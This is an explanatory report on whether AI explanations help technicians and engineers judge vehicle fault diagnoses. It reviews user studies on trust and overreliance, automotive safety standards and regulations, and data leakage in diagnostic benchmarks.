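The Toronto task resembles vehicle diagnosis more closely than the inspection tasks do, because it involved sensor readings, thresholds and several components. Its results give carmakers reason not to assume that a chart of feature weights will help, although they can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The spacecraft experiments are the most encouraging evidence for vehicles, because they also involved diagnosing a complex machine. Their time-critical setting is closer to a driver or fleet controller dealing with a breakdown than to a workshop.

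Most of these tasks also had only two possible answers, so an inspector who rejected a wrong "faultless" was left with the right answer, "defective". A technician who rejects a wrong diagnosis of "pedal sensor" still has to find the fault, and may replace another good part before finding it. Catching wrong advice therefore helps less in a workshop than in the formula above, unless the explanation also helps the technician decide what to test next.

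Workshops and test departments could also try a method that needs no explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed earlier experiments to compare explained AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. The data covered 16 versions of explained advice and 1,423 people, on tasks other than vehicle diagnosis. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not help, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points. A test engineer could write down her diagnosis before opening the model's, and a colleague would then need to look only at the recordings on which the two differ.

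## Do explanations lead people to trust a diagnosis for good reasons?

In the spacecraft experiment, explanations raised trust, but in the Toronto experiment they had no significant effect on it. Neither result shows whether the trust was deserved. More trust helps a technician only if she accepts more of a tool's correct diagnoses without accepting more of its wrong ones.

### More accurate overall, but more wrong diagnoses accepted

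In an invented example, an AI diagnoses 100 cars and gets 90 right. A technician who rejects its diagnosis finds the true fault if the AI was wrong, but settles on a wrong answer if the AI was right. Without explanations, technicians accept 85% of the right diagnoses and reject 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones but reject only 20% of the wrong ones.

| Average per 100 cars | Without explanations | With explanations |
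|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Cars diagnosed correctly in the end | 81.5 | 87.5 |

With these explanations, the technicians are worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 85% of right diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 95% and 80%, a gap of only 15 points. The explanations would still look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy, because the technicians score better by agreeing with the AI more often. They would score higher still, at 90%, if they accepted every diagnosis without reading the explanation.

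The explanations prevent nine rejections of a right diagnosis and cause three acceptances of a wrong one, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong diagnosis is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. It could easily be that bad. A technician who wrongly rejects "pedal sensor" still has it on her screen when her own idea fails, but if she wrongly accepts it, she has replaced a good part and has no second candidate.

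### How much of an explanation people read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw how much each fact about the student had influenced the suggestion, shown as a bar chart, a text or coloured highlights in the data table.

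In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. This result slightly exaggerates how often people skip explanations. The AI agreed with everybody's first choice on that student, so people had little reason to read on, and a careful reader might have refused such an odd instruction. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

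A technician who skims explanations in the same way will miss the errors she and the AI share. If she already suspects the throttle and the model also diagnoses a throttle fault, she is unlikely to study the explanation, even though it may be the only sign that both are wrong.

When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 43% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

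| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with experience who saw bar charts followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. No format clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. That finding matters more than the exact percentages, because Spillner and colleagues did not run statistical tests on these subgroups.

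The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text explanations as with no explanation, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22. Part of that difference may not be due to the text, because the people who saw text or bar charts took part in a later round with a different AI, which was equally accurate but may have made different mistakes.

Overall, people improved from 65.5% correct on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one. The AI alone would have scored 73%, so human review did not improve on the AI's accuracy.

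### Explanations of wrong outputs

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people had to accept or reject each answer. People can also move their judgement only partway towards a model's output. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, in which 218 people rated six job applicants. Everyone saw the applicants' CVs and a suitability score from an AI system, and half of the participants also saw explanations. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

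People trusted the system less and departed further from its scores when those scores were wrong. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. Explanations of accurate scores had little effect on what people did.

Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to help people see a mismatch between the CV and the score, and expected the surprise to prompt them to look harder. Surprise did account for much of the effect of accuracy on trust, but the explanations did not make people more surprised. Recruitment is very different from fault diagnosis, but the result is, if anything, more worrying for vehicles. A CV is easier to judge than 24 signals, so an engineer has less chance of spotting a mismatch unaided.

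### The Dresden experiments

The chocolate-inspection experiments come from a group at TU Dresden that studies how people work with an AI that makes mistakes. In the first of the two experiments, Müller and colleagues used six types of fault, including air bubbles, hairs and scratches. Red boxes cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. The AI made mistakes as often as in the second experiment, and nobody told the participants how often to expect them.

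The misplaced boxes in the second run led to a different failure from blind trust. People who checked the marked bar and found it intact rejected a correct verdict because the explanation was bad. Their reasoning was sensible, since explanations are supposed to let people make such checks. An unfaithful explanation can therefore make people distrust a good model.

Müller and colleagues connect this to about 30 years of research on visual cues, in which a computer marks a suspicious spot for a person to inspect. Marks on healthy tissue in mammograms that did contain cancer led readers to conclude that the patient had none. Marks helped weaker readers find tumours but made the best readers worse. Highly reliable marks help more on average, but people then depend on them more and do worse when one is wrong. A closed circle helps people find a tumour inside it but makes them more likely to miss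 one outside. A carmaker therefore can't expect to remove overreliance just by making its explanations clearer or more often correct.

The Dresden group has also studied railways. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to detect people near the tracks. The researchers had made up its decisions and highlights. Participants judged misses harshly when the people in the scene were in danger, such as when they were crossing the tracks. This is reasonable, but it means a low rating can reflect how bad one error would be as well as how often the AI errs. Trust questionnaires mix the two unless researchers ask about them separately.

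None of these participants were diagnosing a car. According to TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis*, a sister project called HyTec asks technicians and apprentices to draw how a car or a packaging machine works, and tests whether those with better drawings form better hypotheses and find the fault. But HyTec gives them no AI assistance. The project behind the chocolate experiments planned a field study on whether its laboratory results carry over to experts diagnosing faults in a working plant, according to the funding record from DFG, Germany's national research funder.

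### Experience, expertise and willingness to rely

Maintenance staff say they want explanations. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, tested maintenance-planning software for mobile equipment in underground mines. Nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada tried the prototype, which combines routine servicing with predictions of when a machine will need work. The experts were willing to rely on the predictions if suitable explanations came with them. They preferred graphs that covered the full range of the data to partial views.

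These nine experts are much closer to vehicle technicians than students or online volunteers are, so their preferences are useful to anyone designing a diagnostic screen. But the researchers measured reliance with the Reliance Intentions Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about whether a person intends to rely on a system. An expert could score high on it and still accept every wrong prediction. To find out whether the experts would reject wrong predictions, researchers would have to give them a set with known errors and see which ones they acted on.

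People who know the machines may still miss those errors. In 2025, Zhao, Castelle and Turkay at the University of Warwick studied reliance among practitioners who diagnose bearing faults, and treated experience and expertise as separate influences. Results from a small group of practitioners in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance knowledge based on rules that certified specialists wrote, support that distinction. Four of them had worked directly with chillers or air-handling units, the building equipment that the test covers, and together they got 41.9% of their answers right. One person with chiller experience scored 25%, while another who named no particular equipment scored 55%.

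The group was very small and reported its own experience, and the test did not involve AI advice. Still, it shows why years of workshop experience are a poor measure of whether someone can recognise a particular fault pattern. A technician may have replaced hundreds of pedal assemblies without needing to know how the two voltages should relate. She would be confident about pedals but might not notice if an explanation got that relation wrong. Researchers who recruit experts for trust experiments should therefore test their knowledge of the faults in question as well as recording their years of experience.

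### Telling people about a model's limits

If explanations don't reliably help people judge a model, an explicit warning might. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw images of 15 skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma, a heat map made with Integrated Gradients, and a reliability score that showed how similar the image was to those the model had learned from.

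The researchers gave each group of participants a different introduction. One group saw no examples. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a lot, even though the lesion was the same. They all then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with six measures of how good the AI really was.

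Showing good or bad examples made hardly any difference. The warning about distorted images had some effect compared with no examples, but only on the case-by-case ratings, and it affected trust on only three of the six measures. It had no dependable effect on a standard trust questionnaire. People's trust also didn't become better matched to the AI's performance as they worked through the cases.

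Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 images a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But much of that 31% could arise even if nobody noticed how well the AI was doing. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70 out of 100. If the AI was right on 73% of one person's images and 53% of the other's, the same rating is 3 points off for the first person and 17 for the second. The image sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a better guide to how much people responded to what they saw.

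The participants also had little chance to learn, because the researchers never showed them the true diagnoses, and neither did Spillner and colleagues. In a workshop, a technician often finds out whether the repair worked, so her trust could become better calibrated over months, which neither experiment could detect. This depends on the workshop recording the outcome and linking it to the original diagnosis. If the fault returns and the customer takes the car elsewhere, she will wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was correct.

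Another limitation is that participants rated the AI but never had to act on its advice. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated so strongly (0.87 to 0.93) that many people were probably giving one general impression three times.

### A confidence figure as the alternative

A well-calibrated probability that the diagnosis is right is a much simpler aid. It has to vary from case to case, because labelling every car in the invented example "90%" would not show which diagnoses to doubt.

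Suppose instead that the AI gives 80 of its 100 diagnoses with 97.5% confidence and is right in 78 of them, and gives the other 20 with 60% confidence and is right in 12. It still gets 90 right in total. If accepting a wrong diagnosis costs $c$ times as much as rejecting a right one, a technician should accept a diagnosis when her confidence figure $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$, the threshold is 75%. She accepts the 80 confident diagnoses and rejects the other 20, so she accepts two wrong diagnoses and rejects 12 right ones. If rejecting a right diagnosis costs one unit, her mistakes cost 18 units. The technicians in the earlier example cost 28.5 units, with or without explanations. This comparison favours the confidence figure, because it assumes that she always applies the threshold. In practice, she could do better by taking a measurement on each of the 20 doubtful cars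 instead of rejecting their diagnoses. That would catch eight of the AI's ten errors, while checking 20 cars at random would catch two on average.

An attribution chart has no such threshold. It may show that throttle position contributed 0.45 to the fault score, but 0.45 is not the probability that the diagnosis is right, and charts for right and wrong diagnoses can look the same.

A trustworthy confidence figure is hard to produce. On the Clausthal bench, 70% confidence from the same language model did not mean the same thing on every set of recordings. A figure calibrated on one car model may also fail on the next, or on a fault that was missing from the training data. On one image in the skin-lesion study, the AI's melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and its heat map overlapped with an expert's outline by 90%, but its reliability score was only 11, because the image was unlike those it had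 learned from. A vehicle system would need a similar warning for unfamiliar recordings alongside its confidence figure.

There is little direct evidence on which aid works better. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave 196 people either accuracy percentages alone or the same percentages with a picture of where the model was uncertain. But participants rated whole models that recognise handwritten digits and did not decide whether to accept individual answers, so the experiment can't show which aid would help a technician working on a particular car. The follow-up spacecraft experiment doesn't separate the two aids either.

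Users may want to know how good an AI's explanation is as well as how good its prediction is. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) indicated that they needed both. When they wrote their own explanations, they often ruled out other diagnoses, which neither a confidence figure nor a chart of attributions does. For a pedal fault, such an explanation would rule out a throttle fault by adding that the throttle is following its command correctly.

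Having people think before they see the AI's answer may also help. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked it less. But in Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less willing to give it up, which could lead them to reject the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

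*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) found that language models have the same problem. When given a diagnosis from another source, they were poor at deciding case by case which source to follow. This was true on three sets of bearing data and on data from the simulated chemical plant described earlier.

### When an explanation gives good grounds for doubt

A technician who sees a confidence figure of 60% knows to be careful, but an explanation can also give her evidence to check. Suppose a model diagnoses a fuel-system fault, and the explanation attributes most of the score to a fuel temperature reading of −40 °C on a warm day. She knows the reading is impossible and that a break in a temperature sensor's circuit often produces this value. She can reject the diagnosis and test the sensor, even if the model's confidence was 99%. Without the explanation, she would have had to look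 through every signal and might still have missed the bad reading.

This works because she knows something the model doesn't and the explanation leads her to a fact she can check. The circuit-board workers at Siemens could also check the advice, by looking at the marked spot. Without heat maps, they accepted right advice about 80 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and with heat maps the gap grew to about 95 points. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), an earlier version of that study, reports a five-fold fall in the workers' median error rate. So the pattern in the invented example is not inevitable. Good explanations can make people both more willing to follow right advice and better at rejecting wrong advice, at least when they can check the advice at a glance.

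The other strong case for explanations is in checking the model as a whole, as in the bearing studies by Liefstingh and colleagues and Decker and colleagues. A confidence figure would probably not have revealed which networks had learned features of the test rig, since such a network can give correct diagnoses with high confidence on every recording from that rig.

Both teams had many recordings, time to study them, and ways to test their suspicions by changing the input or trying new data. A technician with one car and a waiting customer has none of these, but a carmaker's engineers have them all and could look for this kind of flaw in a diagnostic model before any workshop has to decide whether to trust it.

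## What do safety standards and regulators ask of an explained diagnosis?

Before a carmaker can rely on a diagnostic model, it has to convince a safety assessor that the model's mistakes won't put people at unreasonable risk. The evidence it needs depends on how people use the diagnosis. A tool that reads test recordings can let a defect into production, a workshop aid can send a faulty car back onto the road, and an on-board system can react too late. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, has detailed rules for test tools and on-board mechanisms. These rules concern undetected errors, coverage and reaction time, so an explanation helps meet them only as far as it improves one of these.

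### A tool that reads test recordings

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a software tool by the harm its errors could do and the chance of catching them. According to Siemens, which sells design software, a tool's impact is TI1 if there is an argument that it can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Its error detection is TD1 if engineers are highly confident that they would prevent or catch a malfunction, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. Together these ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL).

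| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means the carmaker needs more proof. According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not. A carmaker can qualify a tool by running it on cases with known answers, such as recordings with injected faults.

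The rating applies to one use of a tool. Bagnara's slides, *The Qualification of Software Tools*, list the configuration and the use case among what engineers must settle before they begin. Suppose a test department uses a model like the Clausthal group's only to suggest causes for recordings that ordinary pass-or-fail checks have already rejected. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but an engineer would probably notice it because the car must pass the same test before anyone closes the report. That use could be TI2 with TD1, which gives TCL1. If the department instead lets the model decide which recordings people review, a missed fault may reach production. Without another check to catch it, that use is TI2 with TD3, which gives TCL3.

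Explanations could justify a better detection rating if they helped engineers catch the model's mistakes. The carmaker would have to measure this, because the experiments with people described earlier had mixed results. Explanations do little to reveal missed faults, since nobody studies the explanation of a recording the model has passed as healthy. In the Clausthal group's July system, for example, a faulty window the autoencoder missed would never reach the language model that writes the explanations. A simpler safeguard is to add recordings with injected faults to each batch and count how many the tool reports.

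The newer specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds little for this use. It contains no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It does have a clause on tools for developing AI models, which could cover attribution software if engineers used the software's scores to choose the inputs of an on-board model, much as the Clausthal group cut its bench network from 24 signals to ten.

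### A workshop aid

The workshop is the least regulated of the three settings. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside series-production vehicles and its interactions with outside AI that can affect vehicle safety. It does not cover how the outside AI is developed, although ISO suggests using the document as a reference where no better guidance exists. A tablet that shows a technician which part to replace would therefore mostly fall outside the document's scope.

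Safety depends on whether the repair removed the fault. NASA's tin whisker finding showed that an empty fault memory doesn't prove that it did. A diagnostic aid that names a measurement to take after the repair, such as the two pedal voltages at several pedal positions, would give the technician better evidence than a chart of attribution scores.

### A mechanism that reacts while driving

On-board mechanisms have to catch enough of the faults that matter. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls:

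$$\mathrm{DC}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i d_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how often failure type $i$ occurs, and $d_i$ is the share of those failures that the mechanism catches. ISO 26262 treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard's typical sensor failures as signals that go out of range, have an offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate.

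Coverage can differ a lot from test accuracy because it weights each fault by how often it occurs. A sensor might go out of range 10 times per billion hours and develop an offset 90 times. A network that catches every out-of-range signal and 80% of the offsets would catch 90% of the faults on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its coverage would be (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.8) / 100, or 82%, which counts only as low. The Clausthal group also balanced its classes, so the 97.40% accuracy of its location network isn't a coverage figure. Computing attributions for the network would not change its coverage.

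The mechanism also has to detect the fault and bring the system to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Engineers work out this interval for each hazard, and for steering, braking or the throttle it is typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For comparison, the Camry's ECU takes about half a second to detect that its two pedal signals disagree.

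If the interval is 500 milliseconds, for example, and a simple check detects the fault in 200 milliseconds and the throttle closes in another 150, there are 150 milliseconds to spare. Mistral Small 24B, the language model from the July study, took 4.9 seconds per window, almost ten times the interval. A car at 100 km/h covers about 136 metres in that time. Even an instant answer could be too late, because a new window begins only once a second.

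The speed of attribution methods is harder to judge because the Clausthal group's run times, 3.5 to 33 seconds, may each cover many data windows. A carmaker would need to know the longest time that one explanation takes on the car's own computer. Delay is also a problem for language models in other vehicle functions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering and finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models.

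The ECU can limit the throttle immediately and save the signals from before and after the fault, so that the fault can be explained later in the workshop. But the immediate reaction has to be correct without that explanation. If the ECU misidentifies which pedal sensor has failed and switches to the faulty one, an explanation ten seconds later comes too late to prevent the mistake.

### Required, recommended or only listed?

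ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that matters for safety but appears not to require it. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) places explainability in Annex D, which ISO labels "informative", meaning that it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO also labels Annex G informative. In the August 2024 draft, that annex listed "attention or saliency maps" among measures for training a model. In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes. Each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe.

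The specification contains binding requirements. Hawkins (2025) quotes dozens of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. They cover safety requirements, design, data and testing, and none of them obliges a model to explain its outputs. However, explanations could help meet one of them, which requires verification to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A network that recognises the test rig instead of the fault has an unintended property of this kind.

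These provisions may change, because a publicly available specification (PAS) is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO (2022) excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and limits the standard to functions that depend on awareness of a situation, such as emergency braking. The standard therefore wouldn't normally cover diagnosing a pedal sensor. ISO gives the similar example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which comes under ISO/PAS 8800 rather than ISO 21448.

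According to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), the machine-learning guidance in ISO 21448 is in Annex D.2. This annex is also informative, so it sets no requirements. The standard's introduction calls it essential for users to understand what a function does and where its limits are. One example it gives is a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off. A clear display would correct that mistake, but explaining how a neural network reached its output would not.

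### European and United Nations rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring explanations, but it applies to cars only indirectly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any capabilities of the system that help explain its output.

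Vehicles are regulated separately. A carmaker needs type approval from an authority before it can sell a new model in the EU, and Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 13. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain further rules under the type-approval and vehicle-safety regulations. An on-board diagnosis would therefore have to be explained only if the Commission included that duty in those rules.

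This describes the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Suppliers should therefore check the text and dates now in force.

A bench tool or workshop aid is not normally a safety component of the vehicle, and diagnosing cars isn't among the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. The Act's right to an explanation applies to certain decisions about people. EU type-approval law gives independent repairers access to a manufacturer's diagnostic and repair information. This access helps a technician find the limits behind a trouble code, but the law doesn't require anyone to explain a learned model's diagnosis.

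United Nations vehicle regulations, which the EU and many other countries apply, require manufacturers to explain a system's design. Under the annexes on electronic control systems in Regulations No. 79 on steering and No. 13-H on car brakes, the manufacturer must document what the system does and how it stays safe when something fails. A testing body then checks the system's response to simulated faults. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as a severe failure or a request for the driver to take over. None of these rules requires attribution scores or a written reason for each diagnosis. Documenting the design of a black-box network may still be difficult.

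### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. ISO/PAS 8800 calls it an assurance argument. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them.

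Hawkins works through an example for a network that recognises stop signs. Based on an analysis of the whole vehicle, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. Another requirement limits the error in the sign's position to 1.2 metres. Hawkins turns these requirements into a score that the network must reach, and lists the conditions in which it must still do so: rain, fog, glare and damage to signs.

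The data come from about 52,000 images of German roads. Because the car is for the UK, the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add artificial rain where real examples are scarce. People who did not develop the network prepare the final test data. The chosen network keeps the required score until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, which gives the carmaker a limit to design around. The case contains no attributions, heat maps or written reasons.

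An explanation could still have strengthened it. Removing foreign signs leaves German roadsides in the data, and a heat map might show that the network responds to the scenery around a sign. The developers could then paste the same sign into a British scene and check whether the network still found it. The heat map would have helped them choose this test, though the test result would be stronger evidence.

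A safety case for an on-board pedal diagnosis might look like this (the claims are invented):

| Claim | Main evidence | Use of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system catches enough dangerous faults | Fault injection, weighted by failure rates | None |
| It reacts within the fault-tolerant time interval | Timing tests on the car's own ECU | None |
| It responds to the fault, and not to a quirk of the recordings | Tests on new drives, and with altered inputs | Suggests which inputs to alter |
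| It recognises signals unlike its training data | Tests with unfamiliar faults and conditions | Little |
| Engineers can find the cause after an incident | Saved signals, and trials with known causes | Suggests where to look, if those trials show that it works |

Priyadershi and colleagues, who work for the chip maker NVIDIA, go further and argue that some safety evidence needs an explanation that shows cause and effect. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a condition triggers a weakness in the AI, the AI makes an error and the error spreads through the system. SHAP produces a ranked list, which doesn't show what causes what, however accurate its scores are.

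Researchers derived 19 criteria from three ISO documents and a University of York guide, then scored six types of explanation on whether their output could meet each one. SHAP met 4, partly met 6 and failed 9. Structural causal models, which are diagrams with equations for how one variable affects another, met 16 and partly met 3. In this scoring, only causal methods provided the evidence needed to identify hazards, manage data and investigate incidents.

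These results depend heavily on how the researchers read the standards. They took "cause" in a strict statistical sense, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did all the scoring themselves, and a causal diagram gets full marks for having arrows even if the arrows are wrong. Engineers can supply the causal chain themselves with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and use SHAP only to suggest branches.

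The researchers' experiment shows why the content matters more than the format. They tested a driving model that plans a path and states a reason in words, using 1,996 recordings of real driving. They disturbed the images in seven ways, including fog, darkness and sensor noise. The causal model they fitted to the results linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the path, while a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed recordings found effects for all seven.

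Some of the failures were silent, meaning the planned path moved by more than a metre while the stated reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched silent failures. In one case, a change in brightness moved the planned path by about 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide what to examine, but not as proof of the cause.

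### The dispute over explanations as evidence

The argument for explanations starts from a gap in ordinary safety methods. Conventional software has a written specification, and engineers can trace each safety measure to a piece of code and test it. For a learned model, the training data largely replace the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards published as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that developers who add data to reduce one risk can't be sure how the data will affect the model or whether its protection against another risk will weaken. If engineers could understand how the model decides, they could assess it much as they assess other software.

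*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) identifies explainability as one of the main themes in the literature on assuring AI in vehicles, along with robustness and the black-box nature of the models. The SKF bearing networks show why explainability matters. They had learned the resonances of their test rig, and more tests on the same rig would never have revealed this.

The same technical report also contains the main reply. It accepts that heat maps can help people understand a network, but warns that an explanation of some layers is "not alone sufficient" because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. It prefers a system that stays safe when the AI fails to one that relies on better AI alone. Its suggestions include a conventional back-up, a monitor that keeps the AI's output within limits, and several different models that vote. (exida (2025), a safety consultancy,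 notes that the report contains no requirements, so this is advice.)

Skoglund and colleagues apply that approach to a battery whose remaining charge is estimated by a learned model. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and, in extreme cases, catch fire. A simple monitor without AI therefore watches voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The assessor can judge the monitor by established methods, without understanding the model. In the study, explainability is only one of seven ways to test AI, alongside statistical tests and deliberately disturbed inputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly proposes a separate monitor as the safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires.

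Monitors can also miss failures. Skoglund and colleagues point out that some safety requirements stay with the AI unless the monitor can intervene for every type of AI failure. In the Toyota pedal, two faults that imitate a valid command would get past any check on the two voltages. Voting between models can fail too, because models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake. Here attributions could be useful evidence against a safety claim. If they suggest that two supposedly independent networks both depend on engine power, engineers can corrupt that signal and see whether both give the same wrong diagnosis.

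For a mechanism that acts while the vehicle is being driven, the case for tests, monitors and redundancy is stronger than the case for explanations. An assessor can check their coverage and timing directly, while a faithful explanation of one output shows little about the next. Explanations are more valuable during development, when engineers have time to follow them up. They may even make the learned model unnecessary. According to the technical report, people sometimes extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as conventional software. If a network detected pedal faults from the difference between the two voltages, the carmaker could program that check directly and assess it like any other rule.

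## What has not been validated, and what would a proper test look like?

A test score is evidence of how a model will perform on new recordings only if no information from the test data reached the model during training. Such data leakage makes the measured accuracy too high. With vehicle signals, it can easily happen when overlapping windows are split between the training and test data.

### Near-copies in the test data

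In the Clausthal group's March network for locating faults, each 500-sample window overlaps the next by 98%. If the group shuffled the windows and put 70% of them in the training set, about 91% of the test windows would have at least one neighbouring window in that set. (Most windows have two neighbours, and the chance that both are missing from the training set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.) The network could then score well by recognising stretches of a drive from its training data.

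It is unclear whether this happened. Abboush and colleagues write that they cut the data into windows, then split it into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They call the test data unseen, but they don't state whether they split the data by window, by time or by drive. If they split it by time, near-copies would occur only at the boundaries, and 97.40% could be a fair score for other parts of the same drives.

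The network that names the fault type reached 97.19%, apparently without any overlap. According to the table of settings, its windows were 50 samples long and started 100 samples apart. But neighbouring windows still came from the same drive, with a gap of only 50 samples between them. (The table of layers shows 500-sample inputs for both networks, so even this setting is uncertain.)

Balancing the classes may have leaked information too. One table lists SMOTE, which creates artificial samples by blending real ones, as the best setting for the location network, but another lists no resampling. The SMOTE version of the data contains about 2.09 million time steps, of which 322,000 (15%) are artificial. The group describes balancing the data before splitting it, so some training samples may be blends of test samples, and some test data may be artificial. It also doesn't explain where it placed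 the artificial time steps in windows that should run in time order.

The group doesn't state which part of the data it used to rank the signals when choosing ten for the smaller network, so it is similarly unclear whether test results influenced that choice. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that looking at test results can influence the choice of features even if no test data enter the training set.

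### How much leakage can matter

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained one network design on recordings of a bearing run until it failed. The network was right 99.9% of the time when they split overlapping windows at random between training and testing. Accuracy averaged 30%, no better than guessing among three classes, when they first cut the recording into blocks and assigned each whole block to training or testing. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. The classes were the early, middle and late parts of the bearing's life, and the researchers attribute much of the variation in the block-split results to the small amount of data.

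Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so the training data could not explain any difference in results. The table shows their results on bearing data from Paderborn University. Each percentage is the chance that the network gives a sample with a particular fault a higher score for that fault than a sample without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

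| Test recordings | Network reading raw vibration | Network reading the envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings the network had never seen | 54% | 77% |
| Same bearings, different operating conditions | 87% | 88% |
| Same bearings, repeat of the same measurement | 99% | 100% |
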